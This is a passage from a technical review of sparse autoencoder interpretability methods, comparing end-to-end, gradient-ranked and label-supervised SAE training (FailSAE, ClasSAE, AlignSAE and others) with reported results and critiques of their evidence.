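Braun and colleagues measured interpretability by testing how well a language model's descriptions of features predicted their activations. They found no difference between the variant and standard SAEs at similar sparsity. At similar next-token loss, the variant scored 0.08 higher at layer 2, 0.10 higher at layer 6, and about the same at layer 10. It also seemed to split concepts less finely. The standard SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", whereas the variant had features that fired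 on "by" or "from" in many contexts.

Layer 10 gives a clear example of a standard SAE representing something that the output barely uses. The standard SAE had 593 features pointing away from the direction in which the activations vary most, while the variant had two. After the first token, the variant hardly preserved the activation's component along that direction (a correlation of 0.26 with the original). Replacing this component with its value from another text produced a KL divergence of only 0.01 from the original output, less than for any other direction among the first 30 principal components. The standard SAE had captured the direction faithfully because the activations vary so much along it.

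### Letting gradients choose the active features

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, left the reconstruction loss alone and changed which features may be active. Instead of ranking features by value alone, their gradient SAE ranks them by

$$s_i = z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|g \cdot d_i|\big)$$

where g is the gradient of the language model's next-token loss with respect to the activation. The product of z and |g · d| estimates how much the loss would change if we removed the feature, and β controls how much this estimate counts. The k features with the highest scores stay active at their ordinary values.

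Suppose the formatting feature has a value of 4 and the outcome feature has a value of 1, while β|g · d| is 0.1 for formatting and 5 for the outcome. Their scores are then 4.4 and 6. With k = 1, an ordinary TopK SAE keeps the formatting feature, but the gradient SAE keeps the outcome feature. Only active features receive updates, so over many inputs the SAE has to learn to reconstruct activations from directions that affect the loss. Shu and colleagues' similarly named method, GradSAE, uses gradients only to rank the features of an already trained SAE.

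Olmo and colleagues found that changes of the same size to an activation can differ in their effect on the loss by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction. The gradient predicts the effect of small changes much better than size alone does.

On GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE and disrupted next-token predictions slightly less. With 32 features active per token, 34% of its dictionary was inactive, compared with 43% for TopK. The larger difference was in steering, where researchers add a feature's direction to the activation to change what the model writes. The tokens that each direction points towards most gained, on average, more than five times as much probability as with TopK features, and other tokens gained less. The strongest features in the two SAEs had similar effects, but the gradient SAE had fewer features with hardly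 any effect.

This steering test is close to what the gradient SAE trains on, since both concern the next token. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the advantage extends to more abstract behaviour. Three people who rated the features without knowing their source found gradient and TopK features about equally interpretable, and end-to-end features slightly less so.

The gradient also depends on which token comes next. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 99.9%, the gradient is close to zero, even when one feature is responsible for the correct answer. If a feature is behind many confident, correct predictions, the gradient may therefore do little to help the autoencoder learn it from those tokens. Replacing the next-token loss with the KL divergence wouldn't fix this, because the divergence is at its minimum at the original activation, so its gradient there is exactly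 zero.

### Does a lower output error mean a better dictionary?

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that SAEs can get most of the benefit of end-to-end training with much less compute. He trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the standard loss, then added a KL term for only the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. With 40, 80 or 160 active features, these SAEs did at least as well on next-token loss as SAEs trained with the KL term throughout, but with 20 they did worse. With 160, standard training without any KL term was already about as good as end-to-end training, so the KL term seems to matter most when few features can be active.

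Short fine-tuning of this kind removed 20–50% of the extra next-token loss that an SAE causes. A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights was enough to achieve more than half of this gain. Such a change can shift the decoder directions only within one shared plane, so it can't give thousands of features new meanings independently. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting an error that many features share, and little from finding features that the standard loss missed.

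*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the opposite approach, keeping the SAE fixed and making small changes to the language model around it. This also lowers the output error, but the dictionary is unchanged, and the analyst ends up explaining a modified network. A lower output error is therefore weak evidence that the features themselves have become more relevant to the output.

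Karvonen also ran SAEBench, a set of tests that measure more than next-token loss. Fine-tuning made SAEs with an L1 penalty better at detecting known concepts with single features, but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and mixed. SAEs trained with the KL term throughout scored noticeably lower on several tests, including the one for absorption, despite a similar next-token loss. Their features may be worse, or may match the network's computation but be harder to recognise with these tests. Karvonen's loss also matched the activation at the SAE's own layer, unlike the losses of Braun and colleagues, so his results may not apply exactly to their SAEs.

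An output loss measures the effect of the whole reconstruction and doesn't require each feature to have a consistent effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) found that, across SAE variants, few features changed the model's outputs along a single direction regardless of context. Features tied to fixed facts had more regular effects than features tied to operations that depend on context. So even when a feature clearly matters to the output, we may not be able to describe its effect in one sentence.

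### Training on one task's output

The same training can use a single prediction, such as a hospital model's risk of death, instead of next-token probabilities. But an output this simple lets the SAE minimize the loss trivially. If the risk score is w · x + b, one feature along w can carry the whole score, with a constant to keep its value above zero. The output error is then zero, so the feature is faithful to the model, but its description would be something like "high risk of death", which doesn't explain the prediction. A reconstruction term helps to prevent this because the SAE then has to represent more of the activation than just the score.

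Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) combined the two terms in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*. Their recommenders turn each user and each item (a film or musical artist) into a vector, then compute a score for how well a user and an item match. The SAE's loss adds the squared error in the reconstructed vectors to the squared change in the scores when the frozen recommender runs on the reconstructions.

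On film data, when the loss left out the score term, the top-30 recommendations computed from reconstructions agreed poorly with the originals. Giving the term more weight improved the agreement, with diminishing returns, but made the codes less sparse. By one measure, each feature's top films were most similar to one another at a middle weight, so matching the output as closely as possible didn't give the most interpretable features.

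*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) uses a substitute for running the later layers that takes less compute. Its method, ClassifSAE, trains an SAE together with a small classifier that takes some of the SAE's features as input and learns to reproduce the language model's predicted label, even when that label is wrong. The method also penalises features that fire on too many texts.

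In tests on seven language models and four classification datasets, removing a ClassifSAE feature changed the predicted label on 10–18% of the texts where it was active, compared with 2–16% for an ordinary TopK SAE. These ranges are across models, with each model's figure averaged over features and datasets. ClassifSAE had the larger effect on every model except Mistral, but the results were close on the two largest models (11.3% versus 11.6% for Mistral, and 17.6% versus 16.0% for Llama). Adding the classifier without the firing penalty also increased the effect of removing features, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain.

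ClassifSAE never runs the later layers during training, so it can still reward a feature that only correlates with the prediction. Le Bail and colleagues therefore needed the ablations to show that their features influence the model. HI-Concept, an earlier method that isn't an SAE, trains on a stand-in for the effect of removing a concept. It had larger ablation effects on six of the seven models, but its concepts were less coherent.

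*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) adds a KL term to non-negative matrix factorisation, another way of splitting activations into parts. The paper proves that a small KL divergence limits how far predictions made from the extracted concepts can differ from the classifier's original predictions. This limit concerns agreement with the classifier's predictions, which can themselves be wrong.

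### The model output is still not the outcome

An end-to-end SAE for a hospital model would stay the same if we shuffled the records of who died, because its loss contains only the model's predictions. It would change if we replaced the model's later layers, so by our earlier definitions it is conditioned on the model output and not on the outcome. The gradient SAE is a partial exception. Its gradient uses the actual next token, so it is conditioned on that outcome, but not on an external one such as clicks.

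An outcome that the network predicts well can still have little effect on the training loss if it is rare, because training averages the loss over a whole corpus. Suppose a warning sign appears at one token in 10,000, and leaving it out swaps the 90% and 10% probabilities of two possible next events. This raises the loss by 1.76 at that token, but by only 0.00018 on average. Now suppose a common template line changes a probability from 45% to 55% at 30% of tokens. Leaving it out raises the loss by only 0.02 at each of those tokens, but by 0.006 on average, about 34 times as much as leaving out the warning sign.

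When Le Bail and colleagues evaluate a feature's effect, they average only over the texts where the feature is active. Otherwise, a feature that is active on 1% of texts and changes the label on half of them would have an average effect of only 0.5%. The end-to-end losses have no such correction, so an analyst who cares about a rare outcome would need to add more examples of it to the training data or give those examples more weight.

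Output-conditioned training may even make things worse if the outcome isn't part of what the network predicts. Suppose surprise is a strong direction in a language model's activations for headlines and affects clicks, but hardly changes the next token. A standard SAE would probably learn a feature for it because that reduces the reconstruction error, whereas an end-to-end SAE could drop it with almost no increase in its loss. The layer 10 direction in GPT-2 shows that an end-to-end SAE can drop even a strong direction. If an outcome had depended on that direction, the standard SAE would have kept the information and the end-to-end SAE would have lost most of it.

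A network trained to predict the outcome itself avoids much of this problem, because its output depends on what it has learned about the outcome. But its SAE would also reproduce the network's gaps and shortcuts. If a hospital model doesn't use a symptom that predicts death, the output loss doesn't reward the SAE for representing that symptom. If the model raises a patient's risk because of the hospital's name, leaving out the name would change the prediction, so the SAE should keep it. This helps an auditor find the shortcut, but it can mislead someone who reads the features as causes of death.

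Arviv and colleagues found a feature of this kind in each of their two film recommenders. Each feature responded to popularity rather than to any genre, and its ten most strongly activating films were on average in the top 1–4% by popularity. Recommenders often favour popular items over a user's own tastes, so an operator would want to see such a feature. Arviv and colleagues didn't check whether it also appears without the score term. A standard SAE may well learn it too, since popularity can be a strong direction in the vectors whether or not the scores depend on it.

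## What changes when labels enter the training loss?

Researchers can add outcome labels, such as recorded deaths or clicks, to an SAE's training loss so that the labels help shape the dictionary. Unlike matching the model's output, this can help the SAE represent predictors that the model ignores.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and classification in one loss

This idea predates modern SAEs. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2008), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning*, classified handwritten digits by learning a dictionary and a classifier together. For an image x with label y, their loss is

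$$\mathcal{L} = C(y, z) + \lambda_0\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term, C, measures how badly the classifier predicts the label from the code z. The other two terms are the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty. A larger λ₀ favours reconstruction over classification, and a larger ratio λ₁/λ₀ gives a sparser code.

In our earlier example, formatting was present in 30% of inputs at strength 4 and the outcome property in 1% at strength 1. Suppose C is the average of −ln(the probability given to the correct label). Without a useful feature, the classifier does best by predicting a 1% risk for every input, which gives a loss of 0.056. The outcome feature can bring that loss close to zero. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, choosing the outcome over formatting reduces the classification loss by 0.056 and adds 4.79 to the squared error (ignoring the sparsity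 penalty). The outcome feature therefore gives a lower total only if the weight λ₀ is below about 0.012.

Labels need a lot of weight to displace a strong property that is irrelevant to the outcome, but much less to add a weak predictor when the dictionary has spare capacity. With λ₀ = 1 and λ₁ = 0.5, an outcome property of strength 0.2 gets no feature without labels, because it is too weak to offset the penalty. Representing it at full strength adds only 0.0006 to the last two terms of the loss and can remove nearly 0.056 from the first.

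Mairal and colleagues' method has no encoder. To classify an image, it tries each label in turn, searches for the code that gives the lowest loss with that label, and picks the label with the lowest loss overall. The same image gets a different code for each label, so the code doesn't describe the image alone.

Another weight, μ, controls how training uses the wrong labels. At μ = 0, training only lowers the total for the correct label. At μ = 1, it lowers that total relative to the totals for the wrong labels. The researchers started at 0, increased μ step by step, and kept the value that gave the best classification on validation data. The table shows the error rates of linear classifiers on two sets of digits.

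| Training | MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction first, classifier afterwards | 4.33% | 6.83% |
| Joint, with μ = 0 | 3.56% | 6.67% |
| Joint, with μ above 0 | 1.05% | 3.54% |

Adding the labels helped only a little until training also compared the correct label with the wrong ones. The dictionaries had only 24 to 96 directions for 784-pixel MNIST images, so they had little room for anything irrelevant to the digits. We should expect labels to help less in an SAE with tens of thousands of features.

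The labels changed the dictionaries themselves, so the improvement did not come from the classifier alone. Mairal and colleagues tested this on USPS by discarding the learned classifiers, computing new codes using only reconstruction and sparsity, and fitting new linear classifiers to those codes. The error was still much lower for dictionaries trained with μ above 0.

In a second task, telling two textures apart, the benefit depended on the number of labels. With a more flexible classifier and 300 training patches, joint training left the error unchanged at 26.3%. With 30,000 patches, it reduced the error from 19.0% to 14.3%. The two dictionaries looked much alike, so someone inspecting their directions might not have noticed that one was considerably better for the task.

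### Predicting when CLIP is wrong

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, apply a joint loss to a modern SAE. They want to predict whether CLIP, the image classifier we met earlier, has misclassified an image. Their labels separate correct predictions from three kinds of error: mistakes on ordinary images, mistakes on corrupted images (for example, blurred ones), and mistakes caused by deliberate attacks. Training has three stages:

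1. Train an SAE with 49,152 features on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs, using only reconstruction error and an L1 penalty.
2. Freeze the SAE and train a prediction head, a network with five layers, on 5% of the labelled images. The head's input is each feature's average over the image's tokens, with all but the 300 largest averages set to zero.
3. Train the SAE and the head together on another 5% of the labelled images, adding the head's classification loss to the SAE's ordinary loss.

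The table gives the accuracy on the four labels, followed by the AUC for telling correct predictions from errors. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings, no SAE | 80.7% (0.776) | 68.7% (0.682) | 63.5% (0.646) |
| Without the joint stage | 85.8% (0.821) | 71.0% (0.734) | 66.5% (0.702) |
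| Without separate head training | 87.0% (0.908) | 72.1% (0.802) | 70.1% (0.774) |
| All three stages | 88.0% (0.939) | 76.3% (0.856) | 73.0% (0.814) |

The full method also beat the best competing method, SuperMentor, which reached accuracies of 86.4%, 74.7% and 72.5%.

The joint stage produced a large gain in AUC, 0.11 to 0.12 on every dataset. But it also gave the head another 5% of the labelled images and five more rounds of training. Ma and colleagues don't describe giving the head the same extras when they leave out the joint stage, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from changing the features.

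Ma and colleagues found that adding labels to the training loss changed the SAE's features. Compared with a standard SAE trained only on the ordinary loss, their final SAE had about a quarter more reconstruction error (0.0019 versus 0.0015). The ten images that most activated each feature were less mixed in class, with average entropy falling from 2.598 to 1.955. In bits, that is like going from six equally common classes among the ten images to four. They also inspected the 5% of features with the highest average activation. The top images shared a class-related concept for 25.5% of these features, compared with 18.6% in the standard SAE.

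These measures favor features that match an ImageNet class, so a feature for stripes or blur would score badly even if it had a clear meaning and helped to predict errors. The final SAE had also trained on corrupted and attacked images, while the standard recipe uses only the reconstruction of ordinary ones, so the training data may explain some of the difference. A third SAE, trained on the same images with shuffled failure labels, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the data.

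### Why did sparse features beat raw embeddings here?

In the probing studies, dense probes usually did at least as well as SAE probes. FailSAE reports the opposite result, and its label training can't be the only reason, because the AUC was still 0.045 to 0.056 higher than with raw embeddings when the SAE was frozen after its first stage. The features can't contain more information about errors than the embeddings they come from, so that information must have been easier for the head to use in the features.

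This may be because FailSAE averages over the tokens only after the SAE has computed its features, so a feature that fires strongly on one small part of an image can still stand out. Averaging the raw embeddings can hide the same signal, as it hid the comfort-care order in our hospital example, and a five-layer head can't recover what the averaging has removed. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token of a text, which avoids this problem.

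The heads also differ. Most SAE probes in the earlier studies were logistic regressions on a fixed set of at most 128 features. FailSAE keeps a different 300 features for each image and passes them through a nonlinear network, so the head can use any feature in the dictionary, as well as combinations of features.

The raw-embedding baseline also looks weak. Ma and colleagues say only that it was trained directly on the token embeddings, without specifying its head or how it combined tokens. Its AUC was 0.776 on CIFAR-10 and 0.682 on CIFAR-100. ORCA, a rule-based method that scores images against a list of concepts chosen by people, reached about 0.85 and at least 0.748 on the same datasets. A well-designed head with access to CLIP's embeddings and thousands of labelled failures should be able to do better. Kantamneni and colleagues, by contrast, chose the best of five dense methods for each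 task.

Based on the evidence, I think the pooling and the weak baseline explain the advantage, but only a matched comparison can settle it. Both inputs would need the same head, the same labels and the option of learned pooling. As a control, testing random directions followed by the same zeroing step would show how much of the advantage comes from applying a nonlinear step before averaging.

### Assigning features to classes during training

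Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, don't add a separate classifier. They learn a table M alongside the SAE, where each entry $M_{ic}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly feature i belongs to class c. If an image has k active features, its score for class c is the average of their entries for that class:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i\ \text{active}} M_{ic}$$

The agreement loss rewards a high score for the correct class y and low scores for the others. Leaving out a standard term that revives inactive features, the full loss is

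$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\Big(-s_y + \log \sum_c e^{s_c}\Big)$$

where β sets the weight of the labels. Suppose a picture of a Siamese cat has four active features, three of which belong fully to that class and one only to a breed of dog. The cat score is 0.75. Training can raise it by changing the encoder, so that another cat feature fires in place of the dog feature, or by changing the table, so that the fourth feature belongs to cats as well. The table has a fixed total, equal to 40 classes per feature on average, which prevents every feature from belonging fully to every class. During training, a smooth version of the choice of active features lets the label loss influence which features fire.

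The score ignores how strongly each feature fires. Otherwise, one very strong feature could determine the score of an image with hundreds of active features.

Stępień and colleagues tested the method on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, using SAEs with 16,384 features, about 380 of which were active per image. They also trained a copy with shuffled labels, which is close to the experiment we proposed earlier for isolating the effect of labels. The table compares these SAEs with two ordinary ones. The "hard" version differs from the main one only in how training updates the encoder.

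| SAE | Variance explained | Class accuracy | Removal score, 20 features | 200 features | 600 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClasSAE | 0.934 | 75.0% | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE, hard version | 0.910 | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.1% | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |
| BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.2% | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| Ordinary SAE with L1 penalty | 0.899 | 76.0% | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

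Shuffled labels give almost the same results as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so the differences in the first row come from the labels, not the extra machinery. The real labels also worsened reconstruction, raising the share of variance the SAE failed to explain from 2.3% to 6.6%.

The class accuracy is harder to interpret. It is measured by picking the class with the highest score $s_c$, without fitting a classifier. For the ordinary SAEs, the researchers built a similar table afterwards from labelled images. BatchTopK's 0.2% probably reflects a poor match with this scoring rule, since a TopK SAE with nearly the same reconstruction quality reached 61.1%. The ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty beat the main version of ClasSAE, although its dictionary was learned without labels. Stępień and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a newly fitted probe on each code or on the original embeddings, so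 we can't tell from the experiment how much predictive information the labels preserved.

The removal scores come from targeted probe perturbation, which fits a probe for each class, removes the features most relevant to one class, and measures how much more that class's probe degrades than the others. ClasSAE did best when the test removed 600 features, but far worse than the ordinary SAEs when it removed 20. With each SAE at its best setting, the hard version reached 0.517 and the ordinary L1 SAE 0.465, a modest gain.

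Stępień and colleagues regard the low score at 20 features as an artefact of the test, because their SAE uses more features to represent a class. But using more features is a disadvantage for anyone who wants a short explanation, and it follows from the loss. The score for the correct class is highest when all 380 active features belong to it, and the table has enough capacity for about 655 features per class (40 × 16,384 / 1,000), so removing 20 leaves most of the class's features in place.

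### Reserved slots for named concepts

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and give each labelled concept a single feature. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, then froze it. They trained the SAE on questions about six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The SAE had six reserved features, called slots, and 10,000 unlabelled free features.

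After ordinary SAE training, they added three terms to the loss:

- **Slot loss.** The slot for the attribute in the question should be the most active of the six.
- **Separation loss.** The slots' activations should not rise and fall together with those of the free features.
- **Answer loss.** A small extra network should be able to predict the first token of the answer from the activation of the correct slot.

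At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active for all test questions with familiar wording and for 91.2% of questions with new wording. At layer 0, the figure for new wording was 16.5%, about the same as guessing. These tests used new sentences about the same 1,000 people.

Yang and colleagues also intervened on GPT-2's activations. When a question asked for someone's birth date, they added the decoder direction of the university slot and checked whether GPT-2 named that person's university instead. Such swaps worked 84.7% of the time at layer 6 with the best strength (the abstract gives 94.8%). The rate fell to 54% at half that strength and to 23% at five times that strength.

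The slots seem to represent which attribute the question asks about, but very little about the answer. The answer loss was still 3.41 after training, equivalent to choosing among about 30 equally likely tokens, so GPT-2 must have supplied the person's university in the successful swaps.

Removing parts of the loss affected detection and control differently. Without the separation loss, the correct slot was the most active in 68.9% of the newly worded questions, but only 4.6% of swaps worked. Without the answer loss, detection fell to 17.2%, close to chance, yet 72.0% of swaps worked when applied at a very high strength. A feature's encoder can detect a concept while its decoder direction hardly affects the network, and the reverse can also happen, so an analyst needs to test both detection and control.

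*Supervised sparse auto-encoders* go further and use labels to fix in advance which parts of the code can be non-zero. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) listed the concepts in 1,500 image prompts, such as blond hair or a boat, and learned ten numbers for each concept together with a decoder. Swapping the numbers for two hair colours changed the hair correctly in all of the more than 50 generated images they inspected, although some edits also changed other parts of the image. This version has no encoder, so it can't detect which concepts are present in a new activation. It may be useful for editing, but an analyst couldn't use it to find out why a hospital model gave a patient a high risk.

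### What do the labels cost?

The most obvious drawback is that someone has to provide the labels. Clicks and deaths are already recorded in the data, but the concepts in AlignSAE and in the image prompts had to be chosen beforehand, which rules out discovering a concept nobody thought of. Rare outcomes may also have too few positive cases to train an SAE. Even in the texture experiment, 300 labelled patches were too few for joint training to help the flexible classifier.

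Labels in the loss also make overfitting more likely. A lasso on a finished dictionary has one weight per feature, whereas label-conditioned training can adjust every weight in the SAE. ClasSAE's table alone has 16.4 million entries. An analyst therefore has to keep the test patients out of SAE training entirely, which matters less when training doesn't use the labels. ClasSAE took about an hour to train, compared with under ten minutes for the ordinary SAEs.

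A dictionary trained with labels for one outcome may work badly for another. In our example with room for one feature, a small enough λ₀ makes the SAE drop formatting and keep the property that predicts death. If the analyst later wants to predict which records a doctor will find easiest to read, the best predictor may be formatting, which a standard dictionary would have kept. ClasSAE's worse reconstruction shows that adding labels made it lose some variation, but nobody has measured whether that variation matters for other outcomes.

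Errors in the labels can also enter the features. If a hospital doesn't record deaths after discharge, the label loss would reward a feature for early discharge as a sign of survival, even among patients sent home to die. The SAE feature that caught mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset would have been under similar pressure to fit the labelling errors if its training had used those labels.

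Shortcuts are a similar problem, and the FailSAE labels clearly allow one. An uncorrupted image can only be "correct" or an "ordinary error", while a blurred image can only be "correct" or a "corruption error". A feature that detects blur therefore helps to predict the label even if it is unrelated to how CLIP fails. The test images had the same kinds of corruption as the training images, so a high test score can't rule out this shortcut. Testing on a kind of corruption absent from training would be more informative.

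Standard SAEs also learn features for shortcuts, but those features often stay separate, so an analyst can find them. A single slot for death would have to combine everything that predicts death, from high troponin to the name of a hospital, without showing which was present.

### Did the network already represent the concept?

A standard SAE is trained without labels, so if one of its features matches a concept, that is some evidence that the concept was already a distinct part of the activations. A match is much weaker evidence when the training loss rewards it, because the encoder of a labelled feature is essentially a probe, and a probe can detect patterns that the network never uses.

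With few examples, a linear probe can find patterns that don't exist. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so a probe with a constant term can separate any 769 activations into any two groups, as long as they are in general position (none lies in the flat space through the others). The probe would fit the training data perfectly even if we assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

Good results on new examples rule out this kind of accident. They show that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the network represents the label as a concept or uses it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their match between slots and concepts results from the supervision and doesn't necessarily reflect how GPT-2 organises information.

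In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", and fitted slots at different points during training. The slots became very good at identifying the two relations well before GPT-2 could reliably answer new questions. They interpret this as the network organising its concepts before learning to use them. But the relations are named in the question, so a supervised encoder may simply be reading them from the words.

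The same circularity affects FailSAE's explanation of CLIP's errors. Among the 1,000 features that fired on the most images, Ma and colleagues counted 703 class-specific features for correct predictions, compared with 586 to 627 for the three kinds of error. They conclude that CLIP's representation loses class-specific concepts when CLIP fails. However, they used the SAE whose features they had trained to separate correct predictions from errors, so some of this difference may come from that training. Repeating the count with the standard SAE would show how much of the difference existed beforehand.

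### Which answers to these problems have researchers tested?

Supporters of labelled features can answer some of these objections with additional tests. The table shows which ones each study has run.

| Study | New examples | Shuffled labels | A different outcome | Intervention on the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mairal and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No network involved |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | No | No | One illustrated case |
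| Stępień and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, with new wording | No | No | Yes |

Free features are the main answer to the transfer problem. If only six of 10,006 features have labels, the other 10,000 are free to represent whatever else varies in the activations. This is plausible, but testing it would require using the free features to predict an outcome not used in training, and comparing them with an ordinary SAE of the same size.

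AlignSAE's separation loss could also cause problems if the label were an outcome instead of a concept. If a slot represented death, a free feature for high troponin should correlate with it, because patients with heart damage die more often. The separation loss would penalise this correlation and push the troponin feature to be less informative about death. The slot would then predict death without explaining it, and training would have discouraged the free features from providing an explanation. The analyst could avoid this by labelling troponin instead, but would need to know already that troponin mattered.

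ClasSAE provides the best evidence that labels can produce features that keep their class associations on new data. It estimated which classes each feature belonged to from the validation images alone, and compared the result with the table learned in training. The F1 score was 0.81 with real labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. However, the paper's removal tests measured effects on probes fitted for the study, so they don't show whether removing a feature would change any of CLIP's predictions.

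FailSAE changed CLIP's own prediction in one case. CLIP had labelled a picture of a truck as a car, and setting the features associated with cars to zero corrected the label. Ma and colleagues give no success rate for this kind of correction. They report recovering 81.2% of the errors caused by patch attacks on ImageNet, but they did so by covering part of the image, not by editing features.

The swaps in GPT-2 are therefore the only systematic test of labelled features on the network they came from. They worked well for questions about a single attribute. For two-step questions, the slots identified both relations perfectly, but at most 7.9% of the swaps worked, compared with under 3% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 spreads this computation over many token positions, so changing one position isn't enough. Even a successful swap only shows that GPT-2 responds when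 someone strengthens a direction. To test whether it normally depends on that direction, we would also have to remove the slot's ordinary contribution and see whether the original answer changes.
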